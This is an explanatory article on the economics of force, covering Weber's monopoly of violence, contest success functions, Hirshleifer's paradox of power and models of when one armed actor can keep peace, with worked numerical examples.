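# Wealth, coercive capacity and the monopoly of violence: when one actor can dominate the rest, and what advanced AI could change

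## What are a monopoly of violence and coercive capacity?

A monopoly of violence exists when one actor holds all the organised force in a domain, such as a valley, a country or the world, and no other actor finds it worthwhile to arm. Force is distributed when two or more actors keep arms, whether or not they fight. Historians and sociologists have mostly used the idea to explain what a state is and how states came about, and economists took up the subject later. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, recount that Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing goods and seizing them in 1954, but hardly anyone followed him until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman began a steady line of work decades later. These economists treat weapons as a purchase and work out who will buy them.

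### Legitimate force and force of any kind

The phrase "monopoly of violence" goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber thought states could not be distinguished from other associations by their aims, so he defined them by their means. A state, on his account, is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. By "legitimate" he meant that people consider the state's use of force legitimate, and he named three grounds on which they obey: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the validity of law.

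That definition concerns a right to use force. Nearly everyone can accept a government's right while brigands control the hills, and a conqueror can hold every weapon in a province where nobody thinks he is entitled to them. Weber took up the narrower question of who holds force later in the same lecture, when he sorted rulers by whether their followers own the means of war and administration. A lord who depends on an aristocracy with its own means has to share his rule with it, unlike one who equips his army from his own granaries and armouries. Weber traced the modern state to monarchs who took the means of war, administration and finance away from people who had held them in their own right.

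In practice, the right to use force is hard to separate fully from the possession of weapons. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, holds that a government can monopolise violence only if people regard it as at least partly legitimate, and that success is also associated with a working administration and the ability to raise revenue. A model that counts only arms omits most of this, though it can capture some of it indirectly, since a ruler whom people accept probably needs fewer soldiers to get the same obedience.

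Force is also only one part of power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from Weber's separate definition of power, the probability that an actor can carry out his will despite resistance. They list military power alongside political, economic and epistemic power, which is control over facts and knowledge. A company that owned a region's only water supply, for example, might get its way without employing any guards. Coercive capacity covers only force. It is the total force an actor can use, which equals the actor's spending on arms multiplied by how effective that spending is.

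### A territory, its neighbours, the world

Inside a territory, a monopoly of violence means that no lord, militia or gang finds it worthwhile to keep an armed following against the government. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) point out in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that even the idea that the state should have such a monopoly became normal only in modern times, though most people now think of having one as the ordinary condition of a country.

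States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. A government with a perfect monopoly at home is one armed actor among many abroad, but it may still dominate its neighbours. They keep their armies, so force remains distributed, but they give way on important matters or pay tribute, a payment from weaker to stronger that leaves the stronger better off than attacking. The government would have a monopoly over its neighbours in the strict sense only if they had stopped arming because arming no longer benefited them.

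Nobody has ever held such a position over the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination.

The same mathematics can be used for all three because the models contain only "actors" with resources and weapons. But this means treating each actor as having a single will. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) explicitly sets aside the problems of getting many people to act together and the quarrels between domestic groups. This is a large omission, particularly inside a territory, where the ruler's force consists of people who might refuse orders.

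### Guns and butter

Resources used for arms can't be used to produce what people want to consume, a trade-off economists call "guns versus butter". Spruyt cites an estimate that equipping one medieval knight with horse and armour took roughly the labour of 500 commoners.

Skaperdas writes it as a budget. An actor has wealth R, which lumps together its land, labour, capital and whatever else it could put to either use. It spends g on arms. The rest goes into production, and each unit yields β units of butter:

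butter = β·(R − g)

If property were perfectly secure, nobody would buy arms, since arms have no value as consumption. Without that security, one actor can expropriate another's butter, which means taking it by force or the threat of force. So each actor has reason to arm, both to protect its own butter and to take the other's.

Suppose a richer actor has wealth of 100 and a poorer one 50, with β = 1 for both, and each spends a fifth of its wealth on arms. The richer spends 20 and the poorer 10. Together they produce 120 units of butter instead of a possible 150, and the other 30 are lost even if neither ever attacks. Skaperdas and Vaidya count this as conflict because they define conflict by costly efforts that work against each other, whether or not there is a battle.

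Wealth limits how much an actor can spend on arms, but the force this spending buys depends on coercive effectiveness, written a, which is how much force one side gets from a unit of spending relative to the other side. A poor actor can have better weapons or better organisation. In the fourteenth century, as Spruyt recounts, massed infantry beat heavy cavalry at Courtrai. A foot soldier cost far less than a knight, though the new armies were so large that they cost more in total. A lord who had put his fortune into armoured horsemen was as rich after the change as before it, but his money now bought less force. A poor actor with high coercive effectiveness can therefore have the same coercive capacity as a rich actor with low effectiveness.

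### How arms turn into chances of winning

What is still missing is a rule that takes both sides' arming and gives each side's chance of winning. Economists call it a contest success function. The chances have to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a side's chance should rise with its own arms and fall with the other side's. The form that most models use, with an allowance for unequal effectiveness, is

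p1 = a·g1^m / (a·g1^m + g2^m)

where p1 is side 1's chance of winning, g1 and g2 are the two sides' arming, and a is side 1's effectiveness relative to side 2's. The exponent m is decisiveness: how strongly a given superiority in arming raises the chance of winning.

If the two actors from before have equally good weapons (a = 1), the richer actor's arming of 20 against 10 gives it a 20/30, or 67%, chance of winning at m = 1. At m = 3 the arming levels are cubed, to 8,000 and 1,000, and its chance rises to 89%. At m = 0.5 it is only 59%. Skaperdas notes that if neither side minds risk, these percentages can also be read as each actor's share of the butter in a settlement reached under the threat of war. At m = 1 the richer actor gets 80 of the 120 units, exactly what it produced. At m = 3 it gets about 107, so the poorer actor hands over about 27 of its 40 units as tribute. These figures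 hold arming fixed at 20 and 10, but real actors would choose differently once they knew m.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, give one justification for this kind of formula. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For suitable distributions of the random factor (the exponential distribution, when m = 1), each side's chance of winning matches the formula exactly. In this model, a lower m means that chance matters more. As m approaches zero, arms make no difference, and as m grows without limit, the side with more arms always wins. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, though he offers this as an illustration and gives no numbers. Most models keep m at 1 or below because above 1 there may be no pair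 of arming levels that neither side wants to change.

Different authors use different names for *m*. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) calls it the decisiveness parameter and argues that a world of armed rivals with no ruler lasts only if *m* is low enough. Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it "effectiveness", which can mislead because elsewhere, and in the definition of *a* above, that word means the quality of one side's force. Decisiveness is a property of the contest and is the same for both sides, whereas *a* favours one of them. Skaperdas and Vaidya attribute such an advantage to superior military technology or favourable geography, so it need not come from weapons.

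The table shows side 1's chance of winning at three levels of effectiveness when it spends 10 on arms and its opponent spends 20.

| Decisiveness | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 41% | 59% | 85% |
| m = 1 | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| m = 3 | 11% | 20% | 50% |

At m = 1, a side that spends half as much as its opponent can exactly make up for it with weapons twice as good. At m = 3, its weapons would have to be eight times as good. The eightfold requirement is partly a matter of convention. Jia and colleagues place the coefficient a outside the power, as the formula here does, so it multiplies the odds of winning. If a multiplied the arms themselves, inside the power, a = 2 would make up for half the spending at every m. The two versions agree at m = 1, where coercive capacity is a·g1 for side 1 and g2 for side 2. At any other m, a claim that one side's force is "twice as effective"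 is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the version.

### Ratios and differences

In the formula above, only the ratio of the two sides' arms matters, so 20 against 10 gives the same chances as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative, the difference or logistic form p1 = 1/(1 + exp(k·(g2 − g1))), in which a side's chance of winning depends on how many more units of arms it has than the other, and k plays the role of m. The choice between the two forms determines whether a monopoly of violence can appear in the model.

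Under the ratio form, a side with any arms at all is certain to beat a side with none. If side 2 is unarmed, side 1 can therefore save money by cutting its arms to a token force, but side 2 can then do well by buying a token force of its own. The two sides won't both stay unarmed either, because even the smallest purchase of arms would raise the buyer's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Hirshleifer showed that the ratio form therefore always ends with both sides armed in the simplest game, where they choose their arms at the same time and compete for a prize of fixed value.

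Under the difference form, an unarmed side keeps some chance of winning the prize, or some share of it, and may prefer that to arming. In Hirshleifer's worked example, k is 0.04, and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The side that values it more spends 65.8 on arms, and the other spends nothing. The armed side gets 93% of the prize, and the unarmed side gets the rest, which is worth 6.7 to it. If the unarmed side had matched its rival, it would have spent 65.8 to get a half share worth 50.

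Hirshleifer's unarmed side would have stayed unarmed even against a harmless neighbour, which slightly weakens the example. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, found that a side will not arm against anybody if it values the prize below a certain threshold, which is 100 when k = 0.04. Superior force does keep the weaker side unarmed if the two sides value the prize at 1,000 and 150. The second side would spend about 33 on arms if its rival had none, but its rival spends about 91, and against that it does better to spend nothing. Ewerhart also shows that there is an outcome between this kind of submission and open war, which he calls insurgency. The stronger side keeps a fixed force, and the weaker side usually stays unarmed but occasionally, at random, attacks with a larger one.

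Neither form suits every conflict. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay fully effective, while the difference form suited a world with refuges, poor information and victors who get distracted. An awkward feature of the difference form is that a ten-unit lead helps as much against an opponent with 1,000 units as against one with 10. Under the ratio form, no side stays unarmed unless the model adds another assumption, and the result then depends on that assumption.

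The two sides in the examples just given differ only in how much they want the prize, but differences in wealth and effectiveness matter more for states and rulers. *Designing Political Order* (Abramson, Awad and Kenkel, 2025) finds, in a formal model of anarchy, that wherever a peaceful order with a single armed actor is possible, one with several armed actors is possible too. Peace between unequal actors is therefore not enough to show that one of them has a monopoly, and one has to look at what each actor gains by arming. Which combinations of wealth and effectiveness leave only one actor armed?

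## Does the richer side win a contest of force?

In the simplest model of two armed rivals, both sides arm however large the gap in wealth, and the richer side may be no more likely to win than the poorer. Hirshleifer (1991) named this result in *The Paradox of Power*. Poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, even though one would expect the strong to grow stronger in a struggle for power. He argued that this happens because poorer contenders have reason to put a larger proportion of what they own into fighting, and he thought it helped to explain why politics so often moves income from the rich to the poor.

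### Why the poorer side can match the richer one

Suppose two actors have wealth R1 and R2, which add up to R. Each divides its wealth between arms and butter, one unit of wealth makes one unit of butter, and they then fight over all the butter that either has produced. With equally good weapons (a = 1), side 1 can expect

W1 = p1·(R − g1 − g2)

where p1 comes from the ratio form of the contest success function. Side 1's own wealth doesn't appear in this expression. Its butter goes into the common pool along with everyone else's, so R1 matters only as a limit on how many arms it can buy.

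Each side keeps buying arms until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit raises side 1's chance of winning by m·p1·p2/g1, and it also removes one unit of butter from the pool, of which side 1 would have received the fraction p1. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

g1 = m·p2·(R − g1 − g2)

and, by the same reasoning, g2 = m·p1·(R − g1 − g2). Dividing the first by the second gives g1/g2 = p2/p1, which means that the side more likely to win must have fewer arms. But with equally good weapons, the side with more arms is the one more likely to win. Both can hold only if the two sides arm equally, and then

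g1 = g2 = m·R / (2·(1 + m))

At m = 1, each side spends a quarter of the total wealth on arms. If the richer side has 70 and the poorer 30, each spends 25, which is 36% of the richer side's wealth and 83% of the poorer side's. They split the remaining 50 equally.

This holds only if the poorer side can afford to spend 25. If it has 10 and the richer side has 90, the poorer side spends all 10. The richer side's best reply is to spend about 21.6, which gives the richer side a 68% chance of winning. In general, at m = 1, the probability that a poorer side that can't afford parity wins is the square root of its share of total wealth.

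| Wealth | m | Arms bought | Richer side's chance | Butter each can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 1 | 25 / 25 | 50% | 25 / 25 |
| 90 / 10 | 1 | 21.6 / 10 | 68% | 46.8 / 21.6 |
| 99 / 1 | 1 | 9 / 1 | 90% | 81 / 9 |
| 70 / 30 | 3 | 36.3 / 30 | 64% | 21.5 / 12.1 |
| 90 / 10 | 3 | 20.8 / 10 | 90% | 62.3 / 6.9 |
| 70 / 30 | 4 | 37.6 / 30 | 71% | 23.1 / 9.4 |

Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, distinguish a strong form of the paradox, in which both sides end up with the same wealth, from a weak form, in which they end up less unequal than they began. The first row of the table shows the strong form and the next two show the weak form. The third row seems unrealistic. An actor with 1% of the wealth spends all of it on arms and can expect to end up with nine times what it started with, because the model puts all of its rival's wealth at stake and lets a tiny army fight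 for it.

Higher decisiveness works against the poorer side in two ways. It raises how much both sides want to spend on arms, so the poorer side needs a larger share of total wealth to match the richer side's spending. That share is m/(2·(1 + m)), which is 17% at m = 0.5, 25% at m = 1, 37.5% at m = 3 and 45% at m = 10, and it approaches 50% as m grows. Higher decisiveness also makes any remaining gap in arms matter more. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when decisiveness is high enough, and the table shows where that happens. A side that starts with 70% of the wealth can expect 64% of the butter at m = 3 and 71% at m = 4. A side that starts with 90% breaks even close to m = 3.

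### Better weapons and better workers

Coercive effectiveness also buys less than one might expect. If side 1's weapons are better by a factor a, the two conditions for arming keep the same form, so g1/g2 = p2/p1 still holds. Putting this into the contest success function gives

p1/p2 = a^(1/(m + 1))

With equal wealth and m = 1, side 1's odds of winning rise only as the square root of a. A tenfold advantage in weapons gives it a 76% chance of winning, and a hundredfold advantage gives it 91%. A tenfold advantage would be enough for 91% if both sides spent the same amount on arms, but side 1 uses its better weapons to buy fewer arms and more butter, while its rival buys more arms to make up for worse ones. With total wealth of 100 and a tenfold advantage, side 1 buys 12 units of arms and its rival buys 38.

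If the advantage a multiplies arms instead of the odds of winning, the exponent becomes m/(m + 1). At m = 3 and equal wealth, a tenfold advantage then gives about a 91% chance of winning instead of 64%, partly because the weaker side runs out of money trying to keep up.

More effective weapons can outweigh greater wealth. At m = 1, a side with 10 units against 90 wins about 73% of the time if its weapons are ten times as effective. If the richer side has the tenfold advantage instead, it wins about 90% of the time while spending only 8.5 units on arms, less than its poorer opponent spends. The poorer side still arms because, under the ratio form, a side with no arms loses everything.

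Being good at producing butter can be a military handicap. In Skaperdas's model, the two sides can differ in how much butter they make from a unit of wealth, and the less productive side buys more arms because it gives up less butter for each one. At m = 1, a side that is twice as productive as its rival buys 71% as many arms and wins 41% of the time, provided both can afford the arms they want. Skaperdas links this to the repeated conquest of rich, settled societies by poorer peoples from Central Asia, and to the historian Ibn Khaldun's theory that conquerors grow soft and then fall to the next wave. He also cites work by Gonzalez in which an actor does better to refuse a superior technology that is free, because adopting it would weaken its position in the conflict.

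These cases don't establish a general rule. Skaperdas points out that productive societies have also been powerful, and that with a more general description of production the less productive side need not come out ahead. A rise in one side's productivity still tends to reduce its share.

### Which assumptions produce the paradox

The equal division at the end depends on everything being open to seizure. Suppose half of each side's butter is secure, behind walls or in a form nobody can carry off. In the 70/30 case at m = 1, each side now spends 12.5 on arms instead of 25. They still have equal chances of winning the contested half, but the richer side ends with 47.5 and the poorer with 27.5. Secure property therefore reduces arming and preserves part of the wealth gap, but it doesn't make the richer side more likely to win.

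Fixed costs make the richer side more likely to win. Suppose an army is useless until its owner has spent 20 on fortresses, training or research. The poorer side then has 10 left for arms and the richer side has 50, which raises the richer side's chance of winning from 50% to 59%. If the fixed cost is 30 or more, the poorer side can't have an army at all. The simple model's omission of fixed costs is probably its least realistic feature for modern weapons, because many of them require a large programme to produce even one.

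The paradox also depends on the ratio form. Under the difference form, a small force may change the odds too little to be worth buying. With total wealth of 100 and k at 0.02 or below, neither side buys any arms.

Attitudes to risk matter too. Skaperdas reports that once the two sides dislike risk, or produce different goods that are worth more in combination, an actor with more resources generally has more power. Schroyen and Treich separate two effects that the simple model leaves out. A rich actor misses a given sum less, which makes it more willing to pay for arms, but it also values a given prize in money less. Which effect is larger depends on what the sides spend and what they win:

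- If they spend money to win something that money doesn't measure, as in a war fought purely for ideological reasons, only the first effect is present and the richer side makes the greater effort.
- If they contribute personal effort to win money, only the second effect is present and wealth reduces effort.
- If they spend money to win money, the two effects cancel exactly when a person's dislike of a given gamble doesn't change with wealth. Under another condition on attitudes to risk, the richer side spends more.

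Schroyen and Treich conclude that no general claim about wealth and conflict follows. But they assume a prize of fixed size, while in Hirshleifer's model the prize is whatever the two sides produce. Their results therefore qualify Hirshleifer's paradox but do not directly refute it.

It may also matter whether the rivals live in the same society. In *The paradox of power revisited*, Cruz and Torrens (2019) model a group whose members fight over the distribution of resources while the group is in conflict with outsiders. In their model, the paradox holds for the conflict inside the group but not for the one with outsiders. If the model is right, the paradox describes fights over redistribution within a country better than wars between countries.

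### How decisive are real battles?

Much of this depends on m, which few people have tried to measure. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated it from two sets of battle data. The first lists the number of soldiers on each side and the winner for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, and the second has 188 observations from the Second World War. Hwang fitted the formula that best predicted who won, allowing for some armies being better than others regardless of size.

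| Battles | Observations | Measure of force | Estimate of m (standard error) | Chance of winning with a 2:1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century Europe | 315 | Number of soldiers | 0.70 (0.12) | 62% |
| Second World War | 188 | Ratio of combat power | 3.42 (0.68) | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the estimates, assuming the two armies are otherwise equally good. The large difference suggests that being somewhat stronger helped an army far more in the 1940s than in the 1640s. Skaperdas had offered the Thirty Years War as an example of relatively decisive warfare. The estimate for that century is below 1, but medieval fighting may have been even less decisive.

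Part of the difference may come from measurement. The seventeenth-century figures count men, while the later ones use an index of combat power. An index that covers more of what decides a battle will predict winners better than a head count, and this alone would raise the estimated m. Commanders also tend to avoid battles they expect to lose, so both samples probably contain few of the most hopeless contests.

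Hwang also compared the ratio and difference forms on the seventeenth-century battles. The ratio form predicted the winner slightly more often, in 67.6% of cases compared with 65.4% for the difference form. A more general formula gives firmer support to the ratio form. It has an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form, and Hwang estimated it at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. The Second World War data gave only ratios, so Hwang could not test the difference form on them.

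If these values of m applied to whole conflicts, a poorer side would have needed about 21% of total wealth to match its rival in the seventeenth century and about 39% in the Second World War. That assumption is very doubtful, because a state that loses a battle may retreat and raise another army, and its budget pays for more than soldiers on a field.

### When armed rivalry breaks down

Even if both sides can hold their own in one contest, the arrangement may not last. Hirshleifer argues that a world of armed rivals can continue only if decisiveness is low and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

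The first condition is easiest to see when each side's arms depend on what it already holds. Suppose both sides spend the same fraction of their holdings on arms, and each ends up with the share its arms win. A side with twice its rival's holdings has twice the arms. At m = 0.5, it wins a share 1.4 times as large as its rival's, so its lead shrinks. At m = 2, it wins a share four times as large, so its lead grows. The dividing line in this example is m = 1. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at the same value.

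The second condition is connected to the first, because more decisive fighting leads both sides to spend more on arms. In the earlier model, when both sides arm equally, each can expect R/(2·(1 + m)) units of butter. With R = 100, this is 25 at m = 1 and 12.5 at m = 3. If each needs 20 to survive, both can do so at m = 1 and neither can at m = 3. If wealth is split 70/30 at m = 3, the richer side can expect 21.5 and the poorer 12.1, so only the richer could survive.

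Both conditions treat each side as a single decision-maker. Hausken instead gave each group a collective action problem, in which members benefit from the group's strength but would each prefer that others contribute to it. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, he found that fighting and production continue together even when m is above 1 and income requirements are strict. This is probably because groups whose members hold back arm less heavily than a single actor would. Greater decisiveness still made the balance gradually easier to upset, without a sudden collapse at m = 1.

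Hwang's figure for the Second World War is well above 1, so Hirshleifer's condition implies that a world with warfare of that kind should have been moving towards a single ruler. Instead, the number of sovereign countries rose fairly rapidly after the end of the Cold War, to about 200 at the start of this century, according to McGuire's *Property Distribution and Configurations of Sovereign States* (2002). Decisiveness in battle evidently doesn't determine how many armed states there will be. One reason McGuire offers is that a conqueror needs enough resources to take territory and must gain more than it loses by doing so.

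### Wealth as a prize and as a defence

In McGuire's model, a country's wealth attracts attackers and also funds its defence. The relevant wealth is its surplus, which is what remains after its people's survival needs are met. An attacker that wins can take this surplus every year, so the country may be worth several times its annual surplus. Luck plays no part in the model. Everyone knows everyone else's resources and how much an attacker must spend to overcome each level of defence.

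A country can keep its independence by making conquest cost more than it is worth or more than the attacker can afford. It chooses whichever takes less spending. If it can do neither, it spends nothing on defence and the attacker absorbs it.

Suppose a conqueror values a country at 2.5 times that country's surplus. An attacker must spend 20 to take the country even if it is undefended, plus 1.5 for every unit the country spends on defence. The table shows three ways to divide a total surplus of 130 between two countries.

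| Surplus of larger / smaller | Value of the smaller to an attacker | Highest cost the smaller can impose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 / 10 | 25 | 35 | Safe: conquest isn't worth it |
| 100 / 30 | 75 | 65 | The larger conquers the smaller |
| 65 / 65 | 162.5 | 117.5 | Safe: neither can afford conquest |

The poorest country in the table can make itself safe from an attacker of any size by spending only about 3.3 of its 10 units. The country with 30 units cannot protect itself, because its value to an attacker has grown faster than the cost it can impose. McGuire describes this as a possible incentive to remain poor. Very unequal and roughly equal distributions of wealth therefore tend to be stable, while some of those in between make conquest worthwhile. These results depend on the costs of attack and defence. If defence becomes much more efficient at a larger scale, richer countries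 can become safe again, and if attack is expensive enough, no country is worth conquering.

Past spending and credit both make conquest easier. An attacker that already owns 30 units' worth of suitable weapons would need to spend only 5 more to take the country with a surplus of 10, which would otherwise be safe. A country with a surplus of 50 can't pay the 65 needed to conquer the country with 30, but it could borrow the missing 15 and repay the loan out of a prize worth 75. The defender could also try to borrow, but McGuire notes that lenders would expect only one of the two loans to be repaid.

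McGuire examined mainly pairs of countries, and adding a third can change the outcome. A country with a surplus of 100 can't conquer a neighbour with 60 if that neighbour can force it to spend 110. But if it first absorbs a third country with a surplus of 30 and keeps all of it, it will have 130, enough to conquer the neighbour. McGuire also warned against expecting real countries to be equally wealthy just because equality is stable in the model, since geography and technology affect how much each country must spend on attack and defence.

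McGuire's model can end with a single armed actor, whereas in the simple contest the poorer side always buys some arms. This is because a defence that is sure to fail isn't worth paying for, while under the simple contest's ratio form even a small force has some chance of winning. McGuire assumes that the conqueror takes everything above subsistence. He mentions but doesn't analyse the possibility that the stronger country lets the weaker keep part of its surplus in return for a negotiated merger.

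## When can one actor hold all the force in peace?

A monopoly of violence is peaceful when the armed actor gains nothing by robbing the others and they gain nothing by arming. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because a ruler strong enough to deter every challenger is usually also strong enough to take whatever he likes. Peace therefore requires some restraint on him other than weakness.

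Many social scientists and political philosophers have assumed that political order rests on a monopoly of violence. Abramson and colleagues found that, in their model, peace with several armed actors is possible wherever peace with one is possible, and generally requires less spending on arms. They conclude that politics inside a state isn't inherently more efficient than competition between states.

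A small numerical example based on the contest success function illustrates how this can happen. It is much simpler than a full model of political order.

### The ruler's restraint and the subjects' deterrence

Suppose total wealth is 100. A ruler owns s and has spent g of it on arms. His subjects own the remaining 100 − s, have no arms and act together. Either side can start a war, which destroys 30% of everything left after arming, and the winner takes the rest. Decisiveness is m = 1, and the ruler's arms are a times as effective as the subjects' arms would be. Each side can see the other's arms before deciding whether to attack. An attacker chooses a new level of arms, while the defender has only the arms it already holds.

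Peace leaves the ruler with s − g. If he decides to rob his subjects instead, a token force is enough, because under the ratio form any arms at all beat none. He can turn the rest of his arms budget back into butter, and after the war he owns 70% of 100. He therefore leaves his subjects alone only if

s − g ≥ 70

The subjects have 100 − s in peace. If they spend h on a revolt, they win with probability h/(h + a·g), and the winner gets 0.7·(100 − g − h). For every division of wealth in the table below, their best revolt uses everything they own, so h = 100 − s. They gain nothing by revolting if

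0.7·(s − g) ≤ (100 − s) + a·g

More arms help the ruler to deter a revolt, but each unit also leaves him with less to lose by robbing his subjects. The most he can hold while still preferring peace is g = s − 70. Putting this into the deterrence condition gives the least effectiveness he needs:

a ≥ (s − 51)/(s − 70)

| Ruler's wealth | Most arms he can hold and still prefer peace | Effectiveness needed |
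|---|---|---|
| 70 or less | 0 | No peaceful monopoly |
| 72 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 75 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 90 | 20 | 1.95 |
| 95 | 25 | 1.76 |

For example, if the ruler has 80 units of wealth and the subjects have 20, the ruler keeps 10 units as arms and consumes 70. A revolt would use up all 20 of the subjects' units and leave 49 for the winner. If the ruler's arms are 2.9 times as effective as the subjects', the revolt succeeds 41% of the time and yields 20 on average, the same amount the subjects have without fighting.

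Concentrated wealth makes a peaceful monopoly possible here because a rich ruler has a lot to lose in a war and can pay for deterrence without becoming desperate. A ruler who owned only half the wealth would always do better by robbing unarmed subjects, so disarming can keep them safe only if they also accept being much poorer than he is. No degree of military superiority changes this, because raising a from 3 to 300 makes a revolt hopeless but robbery no less attractive.

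Wealth alone isn't enough either. In this example, the relative effectiveness the ruler's weapons need falls as the ruler gets richer, but never below about 1.6, so no peaceful monopoly is possible when everyone's weapons are equally good.

### Why two small armies can cost less than one large one

Equally rich sides with equally good weapons can keep the peace by arming lightly. If each owns 50 and holds about 3.4 units of arms (6.8 in total), each consumes 46.6. Either side's best attack would cost 15, succeed 82% of the time and leave the attacker with the same 46.6 on average, so neither gains by attacking.

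The next table gives the cheapest peaceful arrangement of each type when wealth can be divided in any way. In the last two columns, "richer side" means the side with better weapons, except in the first row, where the sides are equal.

| Effectiveness | Monopolist's wealth | Monopolist's arms | Richer side's wealth, both armed | Total arms, both armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None possible | None possible | 50 | 6.8 |
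| 1.95 | 90 | 20 | 59 | 6.1 |
| 2.9 | 80 | 10 | 63 | 5.1 |
| 4.8 | 75 | 5 | 67 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 72 | 2.1 | 70 | 2.0 |

The example is consistent with Abramson and colleagues' general finding that distributed force is cheaper. The cost difference is large when the two sides' weapons are nearly equally effective. It almost disappears when one side's weapons are ten times as effective, because the weaker side's arms then contribute so little that the two-army arrangement is nearly a monopoly.

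The saving in arms comes from a more equal division of wealth. When both sides are armed, neither has to be extremely rich to prefer peace, and subjects facing a less wealthy ruler have more to lose by revolting. If wealth were fixed at 80/20 and a at 2.9, giving the subjects an army would raise total arming. Paying for it would leave them with less to lose, so the ruler would have to arm more heavily.

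Even a very small second army can make peace possible, though. At 75/25 and a = 2.9, the ruler needs 7.6 units of arms to deter a revolt, but he prefers robbery to peace if he holds more than 5, so a peaceful monopoly is impossible. If the subjects hold 0.1 units, he can no longer rob them with almost no force, so he can hold the 7.7 units he now needs and still prefer peace. An army this small matters only because of the ratio form, which gives it a real chance against a token force. In real conflicts, an armed group below some minimum size probably deters nobody.

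Abramson and colleagues explain why an inefficient monopoly might persist even when two armies could keep the peace with fewer arms. Any individual does best as a monopolist who acquires more arms than peace requires. In the example, at a = 2.9, the monopoly with the fewest arms leaves the ruler with 70 units to consume, while the richer side in the two-army peace with the fewest arms consumes about 59. The ruler would do better still with 90 units of wealth. He would then need about 15 units of arms instead of 10, because poorer subjects have less to lose by revolting, but he could consume 75. Society would have five fewer units of butter, and the subjects would have 10 instead of 20.

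A distributed peace with little spending on arms is possible, but armed rivals may not reach it. At a 50/50 split, if one side lets its arms fall from 3.4 units to 2, the other can expect 51.6 from attacking instead of 46.6 from peace. Konrad and Skaperdas are much less optimistic about several armed actors. In their model, lords compete to provide protection, and this competition can use up everything that collective protection saves. People may then be as badly off as without a state, or worse off. Self-government is best for the population in this model, but it has trouble surviving.

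Abramson and colleagues ask which peaceful order uses the fewest resources, whereas Konrad and Skaperdas ask what happens when lords enter the protection business for profit. Their answers can both be right, because armed rivals use few resources if they hold just enough force to deter each other, but many if they compete for subjects to tax.

### How far the figures depend on the assumptions

The effectiveness a ruler needs depends heavily on how war works. The table changes one assumption at a time for a ruler with 80% of the wealth.

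| Assumption changed | Effectiveness needed at 80/20 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| War destroys 10% | No peaceful monopoly |
| War destroys 50% | 0.19 |
| Decisiveness is 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Decisiveness is 2 | 5.8 |
| Any army has a fixed cost of 5 | 2.3 |
| Arms can't be turned back into butter | 0.38 |

Destruction matters most because it makes robbery unprofitable. If war destroyed nothing, the ruler could always take everything and lose almost nothing, so no division of wealth would satisfy him. If war destroyed 10% of the wealth, he would prefer peace only if he held more than 90% of it.

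Greater decisiveness doesn't affect the ruler's temptation, since he wins against unarmed subjects at any m. It does make revolt more attractive at 80/20, because the subjects can spend 20 against his 10. The 5.8 in the table applies if, as before, a multiplies the odds of winning. If a multiplies the arms themselves, 2.4 is enough.

A fixed cost of raising an army makes monopoly easier. The ruler has already paid it, but the subjects still have to, which leaves them only 15 to spend on fighting. Economies of scale can also remove the cost advantage of distributed force, because having two armies means paying the fixed cost twice.

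The last row drops the main example's assumption that a ruler who decides to rob his subjects gets back the money he would have spent on deterring them. If his arms are already bought and have no other use, robbery gains him less. He could then hold as many as 33 units of arms at 80/20 and still prefer peace. With equally good weapons, 21 units would be enough to deter a revolt. Standing armies and fortresses are closer to this case, while a militia that goes home to farm is closer to the main example. The figure of 2.9 is therefore best read as one point in a wide range.

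A more serious problem with the example is that it's unclear why robbing unarmed people would destroy 30% of the robber's own wealth. War between two armies may do that, but a ruler who sends soldiers into villages that can't resist will mostly damage the villages. If the attack damaged only the subjects' wealth, a ruler with 80 would have 94 after robbing them, and he would attack whatever the division of wealth. In a single encounter, a sole armed actor probably has little reason for restraint unless an attack would badly disrupt his own economy. More plausible reasons for restraint depend on what he can expect to collect in later years.

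### When can both sides stay unarmed?

If nobody were armed, all 100 units could go into butter. In the ratio-form example this isn't stable, because either side could buy a token force and end up with 70. Both sides would prefer peace only if each got at least 70, but there are only 100 units in total.

Unarmed peace needs war to be very destructive, and the poorer side has to own enough that it doesn't want to gamble. Suppose two sides own 100 in total. If war destroys half of that, a surprise attacker ends with 50, so two sides with 50 each have no reason to attack. If war destroys 70%, the attacker ends with 30, and any division between 50/50 and 70/30 is safe without arms.

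Secure property can also help preserve unarmed peace, provided war damages it. Suppose two sides have 50 units of wealth each, 60% of each side's wealth is safe from seizure, and a war would destroy 30% of everything. A successful attacker would hold its own 30 secure units and the 40 units open to seizure. The damage would reduce that total from 70 to 49, slightly less than the 50 it has in peace. If the secure property came through the war unharmed, the attacker would have 58, and unarmed peace would fail.

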